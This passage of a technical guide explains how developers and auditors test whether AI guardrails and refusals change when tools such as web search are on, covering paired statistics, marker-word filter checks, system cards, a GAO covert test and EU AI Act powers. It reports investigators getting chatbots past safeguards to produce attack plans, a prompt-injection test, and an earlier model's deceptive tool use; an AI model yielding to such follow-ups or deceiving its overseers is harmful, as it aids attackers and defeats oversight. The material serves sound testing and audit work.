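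Developers can use filter scores to detect a change before it affects which replies are blocked. If a reply's harassment rating rises from low to medium when search is on, a stricter threshold would block it even though the current one doesn't. These scores aren't available when a Gemini filter is off, but Google's "BLOCK_NONE" setting returns them without blocking anything. That setting would be well suited to testing, although Google restricts who can use it with some models.

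A block can also hide what the model would have done. Gemini's empty reply, for example, doesn't show whether the model also refused. Bedrock's record can include the model's original output, according to AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment*, so the developer can score the model and the filter separately. If the guardrail blocks the request before the model runs, there is no model output to score.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

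A filter can cause what looks like an ordinary refusal. The AWS sample code for checking tools replaces a blocked search result with the message "Content blocked by safety guardrail." The model receives that message and may then write its own apology, with a normal stop reason. Only the tool log shows that a filter was involved. AWS's sample uses different messages for tool calls and tool results, which makes the log easier to interpret.

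Developers get less evidence from hosted tools, because their software can't inspect each step as it happens. Some block codes are also vague, such as Gemini's "OTHER", which covers any reason that doesn't have its own code. If a provider's live monitor adds instructions to the system prompt, the response may show only that the model declined.

A model may refuse a request because of its training, the developer's system prompt or something on a web page, and the refusal alone doesn't show which. The developer can investigate by removing the system prompt or the web page and running the request again, but can't remove the provider's hidden instructions.

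A missing record is ambiguous too. AWS's *GuardrailTrace* lists two possible actions, "INTERVENED" and "NONE", and "NONE" means that a guardrail ran and didn't intervene. If there is no record, the guardrail may not have run, or the developer may not have turned on the trace.

### Decide whether the difference is real

Suppose the developer runs 200 harmful requests with and without web search, with these invented results:

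| | Refused with search | Not refused with search |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused without search** | 106 | 14 |
| **Not refused without search** | 3 | 77 |

The model refused 120 of the 200 requests without search (60%) and 109 with it (54.5%), a drop of 5.5 percentage points. The outcome changed for 17 of the requests.

McNemar's test asks how surprising the 14–3 split would be if search had no effect. In that case, each of the 17 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is:

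p = 2 × (1 + 17 + 136 + 680) ÷ 2¹⁷ = 1,668 ÷ 131,072 ≈ 0.013

The four values in parentheses are the numbers of ways to get zero, one, two or three changes in the rarer direction. The result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, but it is imprecise, since an approximate 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.5 to 9.5 points.

If the developer ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate groups of 200 requests, p would be about 0.27 and the difference would look like chance. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that much of the variation in a test comes from some questions being harder than others, and that this variation cancels out when both configurations get the same questions. The paper estimates that ignoring the pairing would typically overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in its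 setting, which was checking whether a faster version of a model had become less accurate.

Their script, which Amazon has published, works with LM Evaluation Harness, a popular testing library. In their experiments, it could detect falls in accuracy as small as 0.3%. The script checks only whether a model has become worse. A policy could become looser or stricter, so a developer testing for a policy shift should use the two-sided version above.

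The developer should also read the 17 changed pairs by hand, ideally without knowing which response came from which configuration. This takes little time and can catch scoring mistakes. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), two models that judged the same responses agreed on only 89.1% of the labels.

### Repeat the runs

Some requests get different outcomes under the same configuration. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received a different label at least once. Temperature, a setting that controls randomness, explained only part of this. At a temperature of zero, which should make a model's output repeatable, the label still changed across five runs for 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes this to small numerical differences in the hardware and to inconsistent judging.

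Similar totals can hide this instability. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) repeated a test of whether models would reject flawed problems. On one set of 18, Claude Opus 5 rejected nine the first time and eight the second. But it gave the same verdict on only 11, because the second time it no longer rejected four of the original nine and rejected three others it hadn't before.

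Any measure that starts with the requests a model refused once, as conditioned divergence does, can make random variation look like a policy shift. In the Opus 5 test, 44% of the original refusals disappeared without any change in the setup. The simplest safeguard is to run the "no tool" arm twice and count how many refusals disappear between the two identical runs. McNemar's test is less vulnerable to this problem because it also counts requests that go from answered to refused.

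Larsen recommends one run at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. The developer can then use the most common outcome for each request. Five runs of 200 requests should count as 200 requests in the calculation, not 1,000, because repeated answers to the same request aren't independent.

Copyright requests were by far the least stable in Larsen's tests, and 89% of them fell below the paper's threshold for stability. A test set full of such borderline requests needs more runs, but these requests are also the most informative. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions whose outcome is unlikely to change, since they take up runs without helping to detect a difference. The developer should use a separate set of trial runs to decide which questions to drop, and should keep some clearly harmful requests, because a change in how the model handles those would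 be more serious.

### What a clean result can rule out

If none of the 200 outcomes changes, the developer can be about 95% confident that the tool changes the outcome for fewer than 1.5% of similar requests. A test in English about insurance fraud provides little evidence about requests in Igbo or about weapons.

More typically, a test that finds no difference in the refusal rate will include a few changes in each direction. If five requests were refused only without search and five only with it, the refusal rate would be the same in both configurations, but the true difference could still be about three percentage points either way.

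A test of 200 requests can't confirm very small differences. Even if every change went in the same direction, at least six outcomes (3%) would have to change to reach significance. If outcomes changed as often as in the invented example, the developer would need roughly 1,300 requests for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.3-point effect, the size Takehi and colleagues found for GPT-5.4.

Someone who compares four arms across ten categories of harm will probably find a "significant" difference by chance. The Holm correction deals with this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The smallest p-value has to be below about 0.017 with three comparisons and below 0.0125 with four, so the result of 0.013 would pass with three but narrowly fail with four. *Task Success Is Not Enough* applied this correction to six comparisons, and the mechanical-limits study to 40. The mechanical-limits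 study also specified its main comparisons in writing before collecting the data for them, to prevent picking the most striking results afterwards.

### Check each filter with harmless text

A paired test may miss a filter that never runs, because the model might refuse the harmful requests anyway. Marker text is a more direct check. The developer adds a rule that blocks a harmless made-up word, such as "bluekettle", and tries to get it past each intervention point:

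| Intervention point | How to place the marker | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Type "bluekettle" in the question | The filter blocks the request |
| Tool call | Ask the model to search for "blue" and "kettle" as one word | The search never runs |
| Tool response | Have a fake search tool return a page containing "bluekettle" | The model never receives the page |
| Final answer | Ask the model to reply with "blue" and "kettle" as one word | The filter blocks the reply |

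Splitting the word keeps the input filter from stopping the request before the text reaches the next intervention point. To test the tool response filter, the developer should ask a question that the model can answer without repeating the marker. Otherwise, the output filter might catch the marker and make it look as though the tool response filter had worked. The developer should also send each request with the rule turned off to confirm that the marker reaches the right place.

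A marker is a better test than an ordinary harmless request. AWS suggests testing its sample tool checks by asking the agent for the latest news on AI security, but if the page the agent retrieves contains nothing objectionable, the answer will look the same whether the checks are working or missing.

If a filter blocks a marker word such as "bluekettle", the developer knows that it reads that piece of text, but not that its other rules work. Its threshold for violence could still be wrong, for example. To check a threshold, the developer needs examples with known ratings just above and below it. A fake Social Security number is enough to test a filter for personal information. OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) uses one in a sample test.

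Providers sometimes supply their own markers. In 2025, Anthropic published a string that made the Claude API return a classifier "refusal", so that developers could test how their software handled it. Anthropic's current guide doesn't mention the string.

### A published test suite

OpenAI's guide also demonstrates guardrails-evals, a testing program in the company's guardrails library. The developer supplies examples, each labeled with the filters it should trigger. The demonstration uses an assistant for a private equity firm and 21 examples. Every filter scored 100% for both precision and recall.

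Those scores are weak evidence of reliability because only four of the examples contained personal information. A filter that missed 30% of such cases would still catch all four about a quarter of the time. The program also sends the examples directly to the filters rather than through the finished agent, so it can show that a filter recognizes a Social Security number, but not that the agent sends its tool calls to that filter. The test covers checks before the model runs and checks on its answer, but has no separate stage for tool calls or tool responses.

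Another part of the guide shows why it helps to record which filter triggered. A request to explain the system prompts, labeled as a prompt injection, was blocked as expected, but by the filter for off-topic questions. If the developer later loosened that filter, the request might get through, even though the earlier test had seemed to show protection against prompt injection.

The guide also includes a program that adjusts blocking thresholds automatically. With the jailbreak threshold at 0.95, the filter caught 75% of the jailbreaks in a set of 16 examples, so the program lowered the threshold to 0.90. It also lowered the threshold for off-topic questions, apparently because the examples had no labels for that filter and its score was zero. Automatic tuning can itself cause a policy shift, so a developer who uses it should rerun the paired test afterwards.

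### Run the tests again after changes

OpenAI recommends running guardrail tests automatically whenever the policy changes. The policy can also shift when the developer hasn't touched it, for example after a change of model or a proxy upgrade. A reasonable schedule is:

| Change | Tests to run |
|---|---|
| Guardrail or threshold | Marker tests and examples near the threshold |
| SDK, proxy or API | Marker tests, then the "no tool" and "irrelevant tool" arms |
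| New tool or tool description | Marker tests and all four arms |
| New model or system prompt | Everything |
| No known change | Marker tests daily, a small paired test monthly |

The marker tests take only a few requests, so a developer can run them before every release. But the full test produces 4,800 responses if it runs 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests three times in each of four arms. The developer should save all the responses with the date and versions, so that they can be compared with a new model's.

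Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A team that runs a paired test every week and treats any p-value below 0.05 as a policy shift could expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed. Before changing any settings, the team should repeat the test with new requests of the same kind.

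## What outside auditors can establish

Outside auditors, such as researchers, journalists and government agencies, can run many of the same comparisons as a developer, and they can often show that a product behaves differently with tools on. Showing why is much harder because they usually can't see the provider's settings or logs.

### Comparing an app, an API and a cloud platform

The same model is often available in a consumer app, through the provider's API and on another company's cloud platform. An auditor can send identical requests to all three with search off and on. Suppose these are the refusal rates, which are invented:

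| Product | Search off | Search on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| Provider's API | 66% | 64% | −2 |
| Cloud platform | 60% | 58% | −2 |

The app refuses most often with or without search, perhaps because of its system prompt. The last column is more useful because it shows that search has a larger effect in the app than elsewhere. The three changes would be similar if a search tool weakened the model's refusals equally everywhere, so something about how the app handles search is a likely cause of the larger effect.

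The three products may also find different web pages, which could explain the gap. An auditor can reduce this problem by asking each product to read the same page, ideally one the auditor controls.

Several other differences between products can look like an effect of the tool:

| Other explanation | What the auditor can do | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt | Copy the app's system prompt into the API request, if the provider publishes it | Unpublished instructions |
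| Model routing, where the provider sends requests to different models | Select a fixed model and record any model name in the response | Which model answered in the app |
| Account history | Use new accounts and swap them between configurations | How the provider has classified each account |
| Random variation | Repeat identical runs | Very small effects |

Auditors can easily overlook differences between accounts. According to *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card for new versions of two ChatGPT models, OpenAI sets stricter limits on sexual content and gore for users it believes may be under 18. Two auditors could send the same request and get different answers because OpenAI estimated their ages differently.

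The same model name can also refer to different versions. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August, Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version under the same name. An auditor who compared ChatGPT with Codex to measure the effect of coding tools would have been comparing two versions of the model. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the August version responded safely to 94.5% of the prompts and the July version to 91.1%. This 3.4-point difference is about as large as some of the tool effects researchers have measured.

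### Detecting changes through an API

Researchers have developed statistical tests for whether an API is serving the model it is supposed to serve. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares many answers from an API with answers from a trusted copy of the model. The test finds no difference if answers from the two sources resemble each other about as much as answers from the same source do.

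"Model Equality Testing" reports that its best test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across various kinds of altered model, using an average of ten answers per prompt. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 produced different outputs from the weights Meta had released. Closed models are harder to check this way because outsiders have no trusted copy, but an auditor can save a model's answers and compare them with later ones.

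A cheaper method uses the probabilities that some APIs return for each token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, published in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly requested a single token and averaged its probabilities. The method could detect a change as small as one step of additional training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, many APIs don't return these probabilities.

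Both methods are better at detecting a changed model than a changed safety policy. If a provider loosened its violence filter, an auditor who sent only harmless prompts would see no difference. Conversely, a statistical test could detect a small change to the model that had no effect on safety.

Auditors also can't use them to compare a model with tools off and tools on, because the tool schema alone will probably change the outputs. Comparing the same configuration over time makes more sense, such as search on in November and search on in December. If the outputs change, the auditor can run a paired test with harmful requests to find out whether the change affects safety.

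A provider that wanted to avoid detection could make an auditor's job harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 study by Cai and colleagues, found that tests based only on text struggle with subtle changes and with providers that send just some requests to a substitute model. A provider might also route requests according to demand, with no intent to deceive, and an auditor who tests only at night could miss it.

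### What system cards disclose

System cards contain results that outsiders couldn't produce themselves, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing the configuration that produced it. The August update is fairly open about one part of that configuration, the reasoning setting. OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest setting, because most people use the models that way, and its capability evaluations at the maximum, because it wanted an upper bound.

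The card gives less information about tools and filters:

| Evaluation | Reasoning setting | Tools | Filters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Lowest | Not stated | No |
| Harmful requests with images | Lowest | Not stated | Not stated |
| Simulated mental health conversations | Lowest | Not stated | Not stated |
| Jailbreaks | Lowest | Not stated | No |
| Prompt injection | Lowest | Attacks placed in tool output | Not stated |
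| Refusals of dangerous biology requests | Lowest | Not stated | No |
| Hacking challenges | Maximum | Linux computer with hacking tools | Not stated |
| Predicting which proteins bind | Maximum | Computer and browser | Not stated |

The first six rows are safety evaluations, and five have no information on whether the model had tools. The two capability evaluations gave the model tools and as much reasoning as possible. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, but the safety and capability scores come from different configurations. Paying ChatGPT users can turn up the reasoning with a slider and also turn on search, but the card has no disallowed-content score for that combination.

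The missing score could be better or worse. More reasoning might help the model detect harmful requests, while search might make it more likely to answer them.

Testing a model without the product's filters can also make the product look less safe than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol scored worse than ChatGPT's previous default model on disallowed sexual content, but OpenAI adds a safeguard in ChatGPT to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users. The score is therefore useful for judging the model's training, but not for estimating how often ChatGPT shows such content.

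OpenAI's own results can differ between tests and real use. Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. OpenAI plans to investigate the discrepancy. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, so they may have exposed a weakness too rare to show up in ordinary traffic.

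Other cards have similar limits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* card uses GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with a setting that uses more computing power. OpenAI tested Pro separately only where it thought the setting could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed. Turning on a tool could also materially affect either, so the same reasoning would justify separate tests with tools.

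Some evaluations make clear which tool is involved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* includes a test called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which looks for a deceptive behavior that OpenAI had found in an earlier model. Anthropic tests coding and computer use separately, so readers can tell what kind of product each score covers. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, considers OpenAI's cards light reading and complains that they omit many things that Anthropic's include.

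### The MIT AI Agent Index

Most agents have much less documentation than these models. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which researchers at MIT, Cambridge and other universities published in February 2026, examined public information about 30 prominent agents. It found no published results from internal safety testing for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23.

The researchers classified 13 of the 30 agents as having frontier levels of autonomy. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of these: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a customer may be able to read a detailed model card but find nothing about the agent's tools or filters.

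A company may have tested its agent without publishing the results, so the index measures disclosure rather than safety. It also describes products as they were in 2025, and OpenAI, for example, has since published tests of dots.

### The Government Accountability Office test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that each took less than 12 hours to produce feasible information for planning an attack. The information wasn't new, but the chatbots assembled it much faster than a person could.

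GAO's investigators posed as ordinary users with limited knowledge of AI. Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that their prewritten prompts failed on every platform, but improvised follow-ups got past the safeguards. The investigators then checked the resulting plans with experts and visited some of the locations. They judged the plans viable, although one had roads in the wrong place and another didn't account for high walls, according to Mascaro (2026) in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

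The developers didn't know about the test while it was happening. This is an advantage of covert testing, because a company can't give a safer version of its product to an auditor it doesn't know about.

GAO's summary omits the model versions and whether web search or other tools were on. Some of the plans included maps, images or the dates of public events, which suggests that at least one chatbot could search the web. The test is good evidence that a determined user could get dangerous help from these products, but GAO didn't run the same requests with search on and off, so the test can't show whether tools made that easier.

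GAO's tests can't be used to rank the companies. GAO ran one test on each platform, randomly assigned two platforms to each of two scenarios, and withheld which result belonged to which company. The investigators began with free accounts and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits. A paid plan can include a different model or different tools, so the configuration may have changed partway through a test.

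Brinsa reports that two companies deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and that GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. Investigators would need the companies' logs to find out.

The companies' responses show that an audit's findings depend heavily on how the auditor scores the test. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three, or about 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. GAO looked at what the user had obtained by the end. Both assessments can be right, since a few bad answers may be enough to help an attacker, and harmless answers can become useful in combination. An auditor should therefore score the whole conversation as well as each response.

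Anthropic told GAO that it couldn't verify the findings, and Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four companies believe their products have improved since the test. Outsiders can't repeat the exact test to check this, because GAO withheld the prompts for safety reasons. Withholding them was sensible, but publishing the model versions and tool settings would help researchers design a comparable test without helping an attacker.

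### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission can now ask for much more than an ordinary user can see. Since August 2, 2026, it has had powers under the EU AI Act to investigate providers of general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request the technical documentation that the Act requires, and any further information needed to assess compliance |
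| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" |
| 93 | Request that a provider comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation.

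These powers could answer questions that outside comparisons leave open. If an app refused less often with search on, the Commission could ask for the hidden system prompt and the filter settings in each configuration. It could also seek access to the model without its filters, to find out whether the model or a filter had caused the difference. It is less clear whether a provider would have to hand over logs of individual requests, since the Act doesn't list them by name.

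Under Article 92, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate a model only after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The evaluation must either assess compliance when the provider's documents aren't enough to do so, or investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models.

Article 92 also concerns models, but many policy shifts happen in the products built on them. If a company uses Microsoft's Foundry to put a weak guardrail on an agent that runs on an OpenAI model, the model may comply with the Act even though the agent is unsafe. The Act lets the AI Office supervise some AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, so the Office can supervise ChatGPT more easily than that agent.

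Other auditors don't get the same access. A university researcher can read whatever the Commission publishes, but the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The provider also knows about a formal evaluation, unlike GAO's covert test. Using both would probably give the strongest evidence, because auditors could use the covert test to see what users get and the formal evaluation to find out why.

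### The minimum audit record

A provider or developer doesn't have to reveal its source code to make a safety claim checkable. Suppose the insurance company described earlier claims that its assistant never emails a customer's Social Security number. An auditor would need at least this record:

| Item | Example entry | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Full version identifier, lowest reasoning setting | One name can refer to two versions, as with GPT-5.6 Sol |
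| Tools | Claim lookup and email on, web search off | Adding a tool can change both the filters and the model's behavior |
| Guardrail | Name and version, attached to the agent | In Foundry, an agent's guardrail replaces the model's |
| Thresholds | Blocks every Social Security number, and violence rated medium or higher | A label such as "Medium" can be ambiguous |
| Texts scanned | User input, email arguments and final answer, but not claim records | A filter can't catch a number in text it doesn't read |
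| Date | Tested December 1, 2026 | Providers update models, filters and software |

The auditor could then set up the same configuration, put a fake Social Security number in a claim record, and try to get the assistant to email it. If the email goes out with the number in it, the "never" claim is false. If the guardrail blocks it, the auditor should try other wordings and formats, because one blocked attempt doesn't establish "never". If the company later turns on web search, the record no longer describes the product, so the company needs to run the test again.
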